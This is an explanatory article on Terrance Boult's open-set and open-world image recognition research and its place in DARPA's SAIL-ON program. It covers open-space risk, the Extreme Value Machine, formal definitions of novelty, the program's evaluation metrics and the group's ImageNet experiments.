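# Terrance Boult and the Image and Activity Recognition Work in DARPA's SAIL-ON Program

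## The DARPA program and Boult's earlier work on unknown classes

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories learned from labeled examples. Its developers usually fix the list of categories before it is used, and it then assigns every picture a label from that list. A classifier trained only on dogs, birds and frogs will therefore mislabel a picture of a raccoon. Researchers call dog, bird and frog known classes, and raccoon a novel class, meaning one that appears in use but was absent from training. Video systems have the same problem with activities they weren't trained to recognize.

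In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) program. It funded basic research on AI systems that face situations their designers did not foresee. Terrance Boult, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, worked on the program's image and activity recognition. By then he had been publishing on unknown classes for most of a decade.

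### The program

DARPA announced the program in February 2019 in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*. In the announcement, program manager Ted Senator gave the example of a chess game in which the board grows, or rooks start to move like bishops, halfway through. He wanted an AI system to recognize that something had changed, characterize the change, adapt its play and then update its model of the world. Existing systems keep applying outdated methods until someone retrains them.

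The call for proposals followed on March 15. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". The definition is broad enough to cover "worlds" as different as a chess game and a visual classifier for automobiles. For the classifier, a new type of car violates the assumption that the list of labels is complete.

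DARPA complained that researchers tended to test their systems on novelty they had created themselves, and it divided the program to prevent this. Teams in Technical Area 1 (TA1) each took one domain, such as a board game or object recognition, and wrote a novelty generator, software that introduces surprises into that domain. TA2 teams built the agents being tested, which had to cope with surprises from generators that other people had written. The TA1 teams had to make sure that neither the agents nor their builders could easily predict the surprises. Each agent also had to operate in several domains, because DARPA wanted general techniques. TA3, a government team, would check the agents independently and apply them to a military problem at the end.

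DARPA also criticized open-set classification, Boult's line of research. It granted that these methods could detect novel classes and even partly identify them. But it said they worked only on well-defined tasks, such as spotting letters added to a dataset of digits or animal species missing from the training set, and did not apply when the environment, task, context or goals changed during use. This is a fair description of Boult's earlier papers, which all deal only with new classes.

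The program was planned to last 42 months, with a first phase of 18 months and two optional phases of 12 months each. In Phase 1 the government team would compare possible military applications, and DARPA would use that analysis to select one. The team would then build a novelty generator for it in Phase 2 and hold the final evaluation in Phase 3. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) gives the hierarchy of novelty that a working group of participants developed during the program. Its eight levels are objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. New classes of object belong to the first level, which the program took up in Phase 1.

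The program also included military work. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled jet must destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles have their usual range. When the range increases, the launchers shoot the jet down. The agent does not detect the change and keeps sending more aircraft, which are also shot down.

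### Boult's part in it

In April 2020, Kitware, a computer vision company in Clifton Park, New York, announced that it had won a SAIL-ON contract, number HR001120C0055 (Kitware, 2020). Anthony Hoogs, its senior director of computer vision, was the principal investigator. His team included Boult and Walter Scheirer, who had completed his doctorate under Boult in 2009 and was by then at the University of Notre Dame. Kitware expected the work to last three and a half years.

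Boult's CV lists him as principal investigator of a $3.4 million SAIL-ON award, "Formalized learning for Open worlds", which ran from November 2019 to May 2023. The dates fit DARPA's 42-month plan. It is unclear whether the money came through Kitware's contract or a separate agreement, because Kitware's announcement doesn't include an amount and the CV doesn't include a contract number. Boult has been emeritus since January 2025, with a part-time research post funded by grants. The program has ended, according to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page.

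### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from the known classes and rejecting the rest as unknown. *Toward Open Set Recognition*, a 2013 paper by Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Boult was the last of its four authors.

They started with the support vector machine, then a standard classifier. Software first turns each picture into a list of numbers, its feature representation, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. The support vector machine then looks for the flat boundary that separates the dogs from the frogs and birds with the widest possible gap. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon may well be labeled a dog. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*,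 add that such classifiers treat distance from the boundary as confidence, so a very strange input can get a wrong label with a very high score.

Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from the training data open space, and argued that there is no good basis for assigning a known label there. They measured the danger of doing so as open-space risk:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

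Here *f*(*x*) is 1 wherever the classifier assigns the label "dog" and 0 elsewhere. *O* is the open space labeled "dog", and *S* is a large ball containing that open space and all the training examples of dogs. The ratio is the share of the volume labeled "dog" that lies far from any of those examples. If a classifier labels 10 units of volume "dog" and 8 of them are open space, the risk is 0.8.

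A classifier could keep this number very low by accepting only near-copies of its training pictures, and it would be useless. The definition therefore balances two quantities. Open-set recognition means finding the function *f* that minimizes

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

where the second term, the empirical risk, measures errors on the training data, and the constant λ sets how heavily those errors count. The ratio uses volume as a stand-in for probability, because nobody knows how the unknown classes are distributed. Scheirer and colleagues presented it as one possible definition among several.

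They also proposed measuring how open a test is as 1 minus the square root of a ratio: twice the number of training classes divided by the sum of the numbers of testing and target classes. If a system is trained to identify 10 classes and tested on 30, the test is about 29 percent open. If the test has no unknown classes, its openness is zero.

Their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first, so the region classified as "dog" is a slab instead of half of all space. In their illustration, the second plane excludes the raccoon from that region. But the slab still extends infinitely between the planes, and Mahdavi and Carvalho object that the method does not bound the space belonging to each known class, so open-space risk remains.

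### Open-world recognition

A system that rejects the raccoon as unknown still cannot recognize raccoons. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) extended the problem to include learning new classes over time. Its system assigns each input to a known class or marks it as unknown. After the unknowns have been collected and labeled, the system adds any new class that has enough labeled examples, then repeats the process with the larger set of classes. Ideally every step would be automatic, but Bendale and Boult assumed that people would supply the labels.

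The learning step had to be incremental, meaning that the system adds a class without retraining from scratch. At the time, training a neural network on 1,000 image categories took five or six days, a long time for a working system to be out of service.

Detecting unknown classes is hard because an ordinary classifier can give their members a high probability of belonging to a known class. Rejecting only the inputs whose highest probability is low would miss these cases. Classifiers usually compute the probabilities with a formula called softmax, which scales the scores of the known classes so that they add up to 1, even when the right answer is not among them. Suppose a classifier compares a picture with the average of each class and scores the match as exp(−*d*/2), where *d* is the distance. A picture at distances 2 and 3 from the averages of two classes gets a probability of 62 percent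 for the nearer one. A picture at distances 100 and 110, which resembles neither, gets 99 percent.

Bendale and Boult therefore required scores that decrease with distance from the known data. They proved that with such scores, some threshold always reduces open-space risk to zero, and they used this result to build a classifier, the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm. They acknowledged that at the zero-risk threshold a classifier may have little or no ability to generalize beyond its training examples, so performance still depends heavily on the algorithm and the choice of threshold.

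### The Extreme Value Machine

The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm relies on distance from the average of a class and otherwise does not account for how the data are spread. In *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015), Rudd, Jain, Scheirer and Boult sought to define more accurately where a class ends. Their Extreme Value Machine (EVM) gives each training example its own range, which depends on how close the other classes are.

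Take one training picture of a dog. The EVM finds the nearest training pictures from other classes and halves the distance to each, since the halfway point is where a boundary between the two would fall. It then fits a curve to these smallest half-distances. The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Under mild conditions, the smallest of many such distances follow a Weibull distribution, which has two parameters, a scale λ and a shape κ. The probability that a new picture *x*′ belongs with the training picture *x* is then

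$$\Psi(x, x') = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where the numerator is the distance between the two pictures. The result is 1 at distance zero and sinks toward 0 as the distance grows. The scale controls how far the example reaches, and the shape controls how sharply the probability drops near the edge. For each class the EVM takes the highest value that any of its examples gives. The class with the highest value wins if it meets a threshold, and otherwise the answer is "unknown".

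For example, suppose the training dog has a scale of 4 and a shape of 3, and the threshold is 0.5. A new picture at distance 2 scores exp(−0.125), or about 0.88, so the EVM accepts it as a dog. A picture at distance 5 scores exp(−1.95), or about 0.14, so the EVM rejects it as unknown unless an example of some class lies closer to it. The cutoff is a distance of about 3.5. Now suppose the training set also contains wolves that look much like this dog, which shrinks the fitted scale to 2. The picture at distance 2 then scores exp(−1), or about 0.37, which is below the threshold.

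Rudd and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by leaving out some known classes, treating them as unknown, and finding the value that best balances correct classification against correct rejection. This works to the extent that the real unknowns resemble the classes left out. The EVM discards training examples that lie well within the reach of another example of the same class. The remaining examples, called "extreme vectors", are enough to cover the class, which keeps the model small and makes adding new classes practical. Boult's group went on to use the EVM in its SAIL-ON work on images and video.

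### Doubts about the guarantee

For years the group considered a method truly open-set only if it had a bound on open-space risk. Bendale and Boult (2016) proved such a bound for OpenMax, a layer that lets a deep neural network estimate the probability that an input is unknown. By the time of *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020), Jafarzadeh, Dhamija, Boult and colleagues no longer thought the requirement worth stating.

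The original worry was that a classifier might label regions of infinite space endlessly far from any data. Many modern networks rescale every feature representation to length 1, which puts all pictures on the surface of a sphere, where no two can be very far apart. Jafarzadeh and colleagues prove more generally that bounded inputs to a network made of finitely many bounded steps must produce bounded features, so one can draw a box around everything the network could output. If the classifier is left unchanged inside the box and labels everything outside it as unknown, its open-space risk is bounded. But no picture lands outside the box, so the altered classifier gives the same answers as before, including the wrong ones about raccoons. The bound therefore doesn't help distinguish good methods from bad ones.

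The EVM can still be useful in practice, since some distances on a sphere are larger than others, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues kept it among the methods they tested. Their more serious concern, taken from earlier work, is overlap between the features of known and unknown classes. A network that has learned to separate dogs from birds and frogs may give a raccoon nearly the same features as a dog. If the raccoon falls at distance 2 in the example above, it scores 0.88 and passes as a dog, and any threshold strict enough to keep it out would also reject real dogs at that distance. They consider overlap at least as big a problem as inputs that lie far from the known data. If they are right, the feature representation matters at least as much as the rejection rule, and it has to separate dogs from raccoons without the network having seen a raccoon in training.

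## How novelty was defined and scored

SAIL-ON needed definitions that distinguished the different senses in which something can be novel. For example, a raccoon whose features match a dog's is new in one sense but familiar in another. The program also needed scores that would work for agents as different as image classifiers and board-game players.

### The formal framework

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) proposed definitions of novelty meant to fit any domain. AAAI, a large AI conference, had published a shorter version earlier that year as *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. Boult and Scheirer (2024) edited a book with the same title as the longer paper, in which members of the program's Novelty Working Group apply the framework to images, handwriting, text, Monopoly and CartPole, a simple game of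 balancing a pole on a moving cart.

The framework first defines the world as whatever part of reality matters for the task. The agent never has direct access to it. A perceptual operator, which covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns the state of the world into an observation. The agent combines this observation with its internal state and acts. For an image classifier, the action is the label it reports.

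Past experience is the record of every world state the agent has encountered. The record is separate from the agent, so a picture still counts as experienced even if the agent has kept no trace of it. A dissimilarity function measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. Two photographs of a dog from different angles may have a dissimilarity of zero if the task is only to name the animal.

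A new world state *w*′ is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything in past experience *E*:

$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

Here *D* is the dissimilarity function and δ is a threshold. Observation novelty applies the same test to the perceptual operator's output, with its own function and threshold. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5. A raccoon whose nearest match in past experience is a dog at dissimilarity 0.7 is a world novelty. If blur lowers the observed dissimilarity to 0.2, there is no observation novelty. Agent novelty depends only on the agent's response. It occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or enters a state reserved for novel inputs.

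Combinations of the three have their own names. The table illustrates them with a classifier trained on pictures of dogs, birds and frogs, including some blurred pictures of dogs.

| Picture and response | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp raccoon, rejected as unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |
| Sharp raccoon, labeled "dog" | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored |
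| Raccoon that looks like a blurred dog, labeled "dog" | Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored |
| Familiar dog with streaks from a faulty camera, rejected as unknown | No | Yes | Yes | Faux |

Not every novelty does harm, so the framework also includes regret, which is how much worse the agent's action was than the best available action. World regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows the true state of the world. Observation regret compares it with the best agent that can use only the observation. A novelty is a nuisance novelty when the two regrets differ significantly.

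In the blurred raccoon example, an oracle would have answered "unknown", so the label "dog" has high world regret. But no agent could have done better from that picture, so observation regret is close to zero. A test that counts such cases as errors penalizes the agent for missing something it could not see. Boult and colleagues say evaluators should avoid these cases or at least account for them.

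Joshua Alspector, a co-author of the framework, uses "nuisance novelty" differently in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021), applying it to novelty that does not affect task performance. The framework's term for novelty with minimal regret is "managed novelty". In one example, Boult and colleagues tested a CartPole agent that chooses each push by simulating its effect, using fixed assumptions about the physics. When they changed the strength of the push within reasonable limits, the agent's predictions became less accurate, but it kept the pole up just as well. A steady sideways force did hurt its performance, because the force changed which push was correct.

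In image classification, which has its own chapter in the book, a neural network trained on the known classes can serve as the perceptual operator, so that the agent receives features instead of pixels. Suppose the network gives a sharp image of a raccoon the same features as a dog, which is the overlap that worried Jafarzadeh and colleagues. The raccoon is then an imperceptible novelty, and the classifier that receives the features could not have done better. But if the network is treated as part of the agent, the same raccoon is an ignored novelty with high observation regret, since a better network might have told the animals apart. Both descriptions fit the definitions, so a result in these terms means little unless researchers state whether the network is part of the agent.

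Each combination of world, dissimilarity function and thresholds gives a different theory of novelty, and the framework allows infinitely many for any task. In general, only an oracle can determine whether something is a world novelty. Evaluators can act as the oracle in a benchmark because they know which classes they held back, but nobody can in ordinary use. After the program had ended, *Open Issues in Open World Learning* (Scheirer, 2024) still listed the choice of a regret threshold as a challenge.

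The framework leads to the prediction that novelty in images will be harder to handle when dissimilarity in the world and dissimilarity in the observation disagree. This can happen when a picture contains several things but has only one label. For example, evaluators might label a photograph "raccoon" when it shows a large dog with a small raccoon in the corner.

### Theories that generate novelty

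These definitions let an evaluator check whether an input is novel, but they don't provide a way to produce novel inputs. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that provides one must be incomplete, because defining the possible worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them results in a closed world.

They cite Pat Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019) as an example of the generative approach. Langley describes an environment in terms of space and time, its structures, the processes that change them, and constraints on what can happen. He defines novelty as a transformation of that description. An underwater vehicle built for coastal waters might meet unfamiliar kelp, which is a new structure, or a chemical reaction that degrades its batteries, which is a new process. By this definition, a raccoon is a structural change because it adds a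 category of object, and blur is a change in a perceptual process. Langley offered only an outline and acknowledged that a full theory would need a formal language for the transformations.

The incompleteness argument is correct but proves less than it seems to. A generator that can only add animal species will never produce a faulty camera, but Boult's framework has a similar limit. An evaluator must choose a space of world states and a dissimilarity function before anything can count as novel, and a change that neither captures won't count. An enumerable set of transformations can also be infinite. A test depends on the agent and its builders not knowing what is coming. Boult and colleagues accept that a generative model can be consistent with their definitions, and SAIL-ON relied on novelty generators throughout.

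The program separated generator teams from agent teams to keep the novelties secret. Scheirer warns that leaked information can artificially shrink the enormous range of novelties a detector has to cover. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) consider secrecy essential but say it makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify.

The program's hierarchy of novelty types changed several times. Langley lists nine early varieties, including object classes, object attributes and context. The final version replaces "rules" with "environment" and sorts the eight types into three groups:

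- **Single entities:** objects, agents and actions. In chess, an extra column on the board is an object novelty.
- **Multiple entities:** relations and interactions. Rooks and bishops that swap starting positions have a new relation.
- **Complex phenomena:** environment, goals and events. Captured pieces that return to the game after a delay are an event novelty.

Each type of novelty includes new attributes and representations as well as new classes, so a vision agent could face changes other than a new animal. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard to accommodate. By the end of the program, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in the military domain.

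It is unclear how well the hierarchy predicts difficulty. Langley hypothesized that agents would recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. But Holder and colleagues concluded that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and Scheirer asked whether the hierarchy has any theoretical basis.

### Representation edit distance

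Alspector's representation edit distance (RED) was an attempt to predict difficulty. Boult's framework measures how far an input lies from past experience, whereas RED measures how much an agent's knowledge has to change. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{RED} = \frac{C_{\text{post}} - C_{\text{pre}}}{C_{\text{post}}}$$

where the two terms are the lengths of compressed descriptions. The "pre" description covers the best solution for the training data, and the "post" description covers a solution that performs acceptably after the novelty. If a compact description of the known animals takes 800 bits and one that includes raccoons takes 1,000, RED is 0.2. To estimate the difficulty for a particular agent, Alspector divides RED by the sum of its prior knowledge and its relevant experience, so the same novelty is easier for an agent that starts with more.

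RED measures the degree of novelty instead of giving a yes or no, but it is hard to apply. No program can compute the shortest possible description of an arbitrary object, so ordinary compression has to approximate it. The calculation also requires a good solution to the changed task, so someone must solve the task before its difficulty can be measured. Alspector suggests subtraction as one way to count the edits, but it gives zero whenever new knowledge replaces old knowledge of the same length, as could happen when rooks and bishops swap places. Alspector acknowledged that the idea still needed theoretical and experimental work, and the program's scores for vision agents do not use RED.

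### The test for vision agents

SAIL-ON's vision work covered image classification, document transcription and activity recognition in video. According to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client's documentation!*, the test software came from work under the contract that Kitware had announced.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* defines a trial as a sequence of images or videos that begins without novelty, then introduces it at some point and continues with it to the end. The software sends the agent a small batch at a time, and the agent reports how likely it is that the world has changed. The agent also gives each image a score for each of the K known classes and one for "unknown". If the known classes are dogs, birds and frogs, K is 3 and each image gets four scores. The agent may revise its internal model in any way during the trial, but the list of possible answers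 stays the same.

The test has two versions. In system detection, the agent must detect the change by itself. In given detection, the software identifies the image or video where novelty begins. The second version shows how well an agent handles novelty when late or false alarms cannot interfere.

OND gives no credit for telling one new class from another, so an agent that puts raccoons and foxes together under "unknown" can score as well as one that separates them. The software also supported Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA), a protocol that does give credit for this. Under CONDDA, an agent that had discovered two new classes would add a score for each, giving six scores per image instead of four. But DARPA did not use CONDDA in its evaluation, according to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*.

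In the program's final phase, DARPA expected agents to characterize novelties in terms of the hierarchy. Holder and colleagues report that this ability did not significantly help agents adapt to novelty.

### Scores for detection

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* lists the measures, numbered M1 to M6. M2 is the percentage of trials in which the agent correctly detects the change. M1 is the average number of novel inputs the agent misses before detecting the change, counting only trials with a correct detection. An additional measure, M2.1, is the percentage of trials with a false alarm before novelty begins.

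*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, explains that standard measures such as accuracy would be misleading here. In a trial with 10 ordinary images followed by 90 novel ones, an agent whose alarm is on from the start is right about 90 of the 100 images, although it has detected nothing. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two periods equal weight, scores this agent at 50 percent, the same as an agent that never raises the alarm.

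M1 and M2 depend on what counts as a correct detection. Suppose an agent goes through four trials. It raises the alarm after missing 12 novel images in the first trial and 48 in the second. In the third, the alarm comes on before novelty begins and stays on. In the fourth, it never comes on.

| Treatment of the early alarm | M2 | M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 of 4, or 50% | (12 + 48) / 2 = 30 |
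| Detection with no delay | 3 of 4, or 75% | (12 + 48 + 0) / 3 = 20 |

Pinto et al. and Holder et al. both treat an early alarm as a failure, so the correct scores are 50 percent and 30. The formula in *Program Metrics* is less clear, because its condition for a correctly detected trial refers only to the period after novelty begins.

Using the public code to reproduce M1 could give misleading results. In DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics*, one function counts the novel images up to and including the one that triggers the alarm. It ignores everything before novelty begins, so it returns 1 if the alarm is already on. It also returns 1 for a complete miss, because it searches a list for the first "yes" and returns the first position if there is none. For the four trials, it returns 13, 49, 1 and 1, an average of 16. A second function records where novelty begins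 and where the agent first detects it, which evaluators could use to exclude early alarms and misses.

The strict rule makes trials harder when more images come before novelty. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm on each image, independent of the others, will spoil about 39 percent of trials with 500 images before novelty and 63 percent of trials with 1,000. Pinto and colleagues describe their measures as independent of the number of images before novelty, which is true of the formulas but not of an agent's chance of avoiding a false alarm.

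M1 can also improve when an agent gets worse, because missed trials are left out of the average. If the agent in the example had missed the change in the second trial, M1 would have fallen from 30 to 12. Only M2 would have reflected the miss, by dropping to 25 percent.

### Scores against a baseline

M3 to M6 measure how well the agent does its task after novelty begins. Each compares the agent with a baseline, a state-of-the-art system that has no special means of handling novelty. In *Program Metrics*, M3 and M4 share a formula:

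$$\text{M3, M4} = \frac{\text{agent's performance after novelty}}{\text{baseline's performance before novelty}}$$

The agent's figure comes from the last 100 samples of the trial, by which time it has had a chance to adapt. M5 covers the whole period after novelty begins and gives the agent's share of the combined performance:

$$\text{M5} = \frac{\text{agent after}}{\text{agent after} + \text{baseline after}}$$

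M6 divides the agent's performance by the baseline's over the last 100 samples. The program then averages each measure over all the trials.

Dividing by a baseline makes it possible to compare domains that use different units, but it hides how good the agent is. Here are two invented cases, in which accuracy stays constant once novelty has begun:

| Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | M3, M4 | M5 | M6 |
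|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 25% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.2 |

The scores are identical, although the second agent is wrong more than twice as often as it is right.

None of the four measures uses the agent's own performance before novelty. Suppose an agent drops from 90 to 72 percent and never recovers. If the baseline started at 80 percent, the agent gets 0.9 on M3, which looks like a good recovery but only reflects that the agent started higher than the baseline. A novelty that makes the task easier, which Pinto and colleagues call a "bonus" novelty, can also raise M3 without any adaptation.

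An agent can also score well by overusing the "unknown" answer. If 70 of every 100 images after the change belong to new classes, an agent that always answers "unknown" reaches 70 percent accuracy, while a baseline that never gives this answer cannot exceed 30 percent. The agent would get at least 0.7 on M5 and 2.3 on M6, even though it no longer recognizes any of the known classes. The public code also calculates plain accuracy before and after novelty, and separately on the novel images, which would expose this strategy.

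The definitions also differ between documents. Holder and colleagues define M6 as a share, like M5, and calculate it on the last 10 percent of inputs after the change instead of the last 100. An agent that ties with the baseline then gets 0.5 instead of 1. Pinto and colleagues also define M3 as a share. A score of 0.75 on M3 then means that the agent performs three times as well as the baseline did earlier, instead of falling short of it.

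DARPA does not appear to have published M1 to M6 scores for the vision agents. Holder and colleagues mention three major evaluations and describe general lessons but give no scores. One lesson is that performance after novelty did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents kept working without adapting because their methods did not rely on the details that had changed.

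## New classes in images

DARPA may not have published the vision agents' scores, but Boult's group published its own experiments during the program. In three of these studies, agents face progressively harder tasks using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In one, the agent only has to notice that unknown classes have become more common. In another, it also has to learn the new classes from labels that people supply. In the hardest, it has to form new classes without any labels.

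### Noticing a change

A classifier makes mistakes even when nothing has changed, and in ordinary use nobody checks its answers. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2020), Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues asked whether the classifier's scores alone could reveal an increase in images from unknown classes. DARPA funded the work under the contract that Kitware had announced.

Their network classified images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet's 2012 edition and labeled 79.3 percent of the validation images correctly. The unknown classes came from the 2010 edition. Earlier papers reported 360 classes there that were missing from the 2012 edition, but many were the same classes under other names, such as "ax" and "hatchet". After a computer search and a manual check for such duplicates, 166 classes remained.

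Each trial had 4,000 images in batches of 100. In the first half, 1 percent of the images were unknown. In the second half, the share rose to a level between 2 and 25 percent, and the group ran 10,000 trials at each of the 24 levels. At the lowest level, the agent had to distinguish batches averaging one unknown image from batches averaging two, while the classifier got about 20 known images wrong in every batch.

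The baseline method averages the highest softmax probability of each image and raises the alarm when the average falls. But the scores can spread out without any change in their average. The group therefore fitted a bell curve to each batch and measured how far it differed from the curve for the training data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{r^2 + d^2 - 1}{2} - \ln r$$

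Here *r* is the standard deviation of the batch divided by that of the training data, and *d* is the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the training data. If both means are 0.8 but the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the baseline detects no change, while the divergence goes from 0 to 0.22. The group applied this method to softmax scores and to scores from the EVM. Another method checked whether the EVM rated more images than usual as likely to be unknown.

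With batches of 100, all the new methods did about equally well and much better than the baseline. With batches of 20 or 25, the methods that used the EVM clearly outperformed the one that used softmax. But when the group set the threshold strictly enough to avoid all false alarms, even the best method missed the change in 5.68 percent of trials. The group attributed the failures to overlap between the features of known and unknown classes.

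These methods use only scores, so they cannot distinguish between different causes of a change in the scores. A run of blurred pictures of known animals could trigger the same alarm as a run of raccoon pictures. The experiment did not test this because it changed only the share of unknown classes.

### Learning from labels

Dhamija, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) began *Self-Supervised Features Improve Open-World Learning* by criticizing the group's own earlier tests. Rudd and colleagues had used a network already trained with labels for the supposedly unknown classes, which made those classes unrealistically easy to separate. The earlier tests had also given the agent labels for every picture of a new class, even those it had mistaken for known classes. In the new test, the agent gets labels only for the pictures it marks as unknown, so a picture of a new class that it mistakes for a known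 one, such as a raccoon taken for a dog, never gets a label.

The test has two versions. OW-100 starts with 50 ImageNet classes and adds 50 more, 5 or 10 at a time. OW-500 continues to 500 classes.

In the paper, Dhamija and colleagues mainly propose using self-supervised features to reduce the overlap between known and unknown classes. Self-supervised learning trains a network on pictures without labels, for example by making it produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture. They built two agents on such features. The fixed agent fits an EVM to each new class. The adaptive agent trains a small extra network at each increment and keeps 20 examples of each old class so that it does not forget them.

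The first test covered learning alone, with no unknowns to reject. PODNet was the best earlier method. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are smaller and larger versions of a standard network, and SwAV and MoCo v2 are self-supervised training methods.

| Method | Accuracy, 1 new class per increment | Accuracy, 10 new classes per increment |
|---|---|---|
| PODNet | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Fixed agent, SwAV, ResNet-50 | 64.5% | 78.1% |
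| Adaptive agent, SwAV, ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive agent, MoCo v2, ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Adaptive agent, MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| Adaptive agent, labels for first 50 classes, ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 63.5% |

Self-supervised features add about 20 points, as a comparison of the SwAV agent with the last row shows. Network size also matters. PODNet's results come from the smaller network, and with a network of that size the adaptive agent falls behind PODNet when 10 classes arrive at once.

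The self-supervised networks in the table had also seen unlabeled pictures of all the ImageNet classes, including the ones that later arrived as new. Dhamija and colleagues call such classes "out-of-label" to distinguish them from classes the network has never seen. To measure the difference, they trained other networks on OpenImages, which also mostly shows objects, and on Places, which shows scenes. They set the threshold so that the adaptive agent caught half of the unknowns on OW-100, with five new classes per increment. The agent labeled 73 percent of the known images correctly with ImageNet features, 57 percent with OpenImages features and 55 percent with Places features. Much of the advantage therefore came from having seen pictures of the new classes during training.

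Catching half of the unknowns is a lenient standard. With ImageNet features, the share of known images that the agent labels correctly falls to 62 percent when it catches 70 percent of the unknowns, and to 38 percent when it catches 90 percent.

The paper's combined score, open-world accuracy, should give credit for correct rejections, but it seems not to have done so in the adaptive agent's results on OW-100. With five new classes per increment, the score is about 0.93 times the accuracy on known classes, no matter how many unknowns the agent catches. With ten new classes, it is about 0.87 times that accuracy. Both ratios match the average share of known classes in the test.

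Dhamija and colleagues also write that the fixed agent does not forget, because it adds new classes without changing the old ones. But in an EVM, adding raccoons should shrink the reach of nearby dog examples. In *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022) built a version that makes this correction only for examples with a new neighbor close enough to matter. The result is identical to full retraining as long as the model discards no examples. The method cut training time by a factor of 28, but the speedup depends on the settings. In a test on handwritten digits, the share of examples that needed an update ranged from 0.56 percent with very small batches to 99.5 percent with large ones.

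### Learning without labels

In their review of open-world learning, Jafarzadeh and colleagues removed the human labelers. The known classes were again the 1,000 from 2012, and the unknown classes came from the same 166. Each trial mixed 2,500 known and 2,500 unknown images. The unknown images belonged to 5, 10, 25 or 50 classes, so each unknown class had between 50 and 500 images.

A typical agent works as follows:

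1. Two networks turn each picture into features. One learned from ImageNet labels, and the other learned from Places without labels. Neither changes during the trial.
2. The agent compares its confidence with a threshold that accepts 95 percent of known validation images. If the confidence is too low, it checks whether the picture fits a class it has already discovered. If not, the picture goes into a buffer.
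3. Once the buffer holds 250 pictures, a clustering algorithm called FINCH groups pictures that are close neighbors.
4. The agent rejects clusters of fewer than 20 pictures. A small classifier then measures how spread out each remaining cluster is and rejects the ones that probably mix several classes.
5. Every picture in an accepted cluster gets the same invented label, or pseudo-label.
6. The agent learns the cluster as a new class. Pictures from rejected clusters stay in the buffer until more arrive.

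Jafarzadeh and colleagues use the term "management" for deciding when to cluster and which clusters to accept. Creating too few clusters is dangerous because an agent that has merged two classes cannot separate them later. If the agent creates too many, each new class covers only part of a real class.

The group built seven managed agents. Six use an ordinary classifier for the known classes and a separate method, such as the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm or an EVM, for the discovered ones. The seventh uses a single EVM for both. The group also changed the EVM. The original version extends each known class halfway to its nearest neighbor, which leaves no room for an undiscovered class in between, so the new version multiplies the distance by 0.45 instead of 0.5.

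The score combines label accuracy on the known images that the agent accepts with B3 on the unknown images that it rejects or puts into discovered classes. B3 measures how well the agent's groups match the true classes. All other images count as zero. Suppose the agent is given 50 known and 50 unknown images. It accepts 45 of the known ones with 80 percent accuracy and recognizes 30 of the unknown ones as new with a B3 of 0.5. Its score is (45 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.51.

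The table gives average scores over the last 1,000 images of five trials.

| Agent | 5 unknown classes | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single EVM, managed | 0.594 | 0.557 | 0.467 | 0.404 |
| Single EVM, unmanaged | 0.461 | 0.438 | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Best managed agent | 0.594 | 0.557 | 0.467 | 0.442 |
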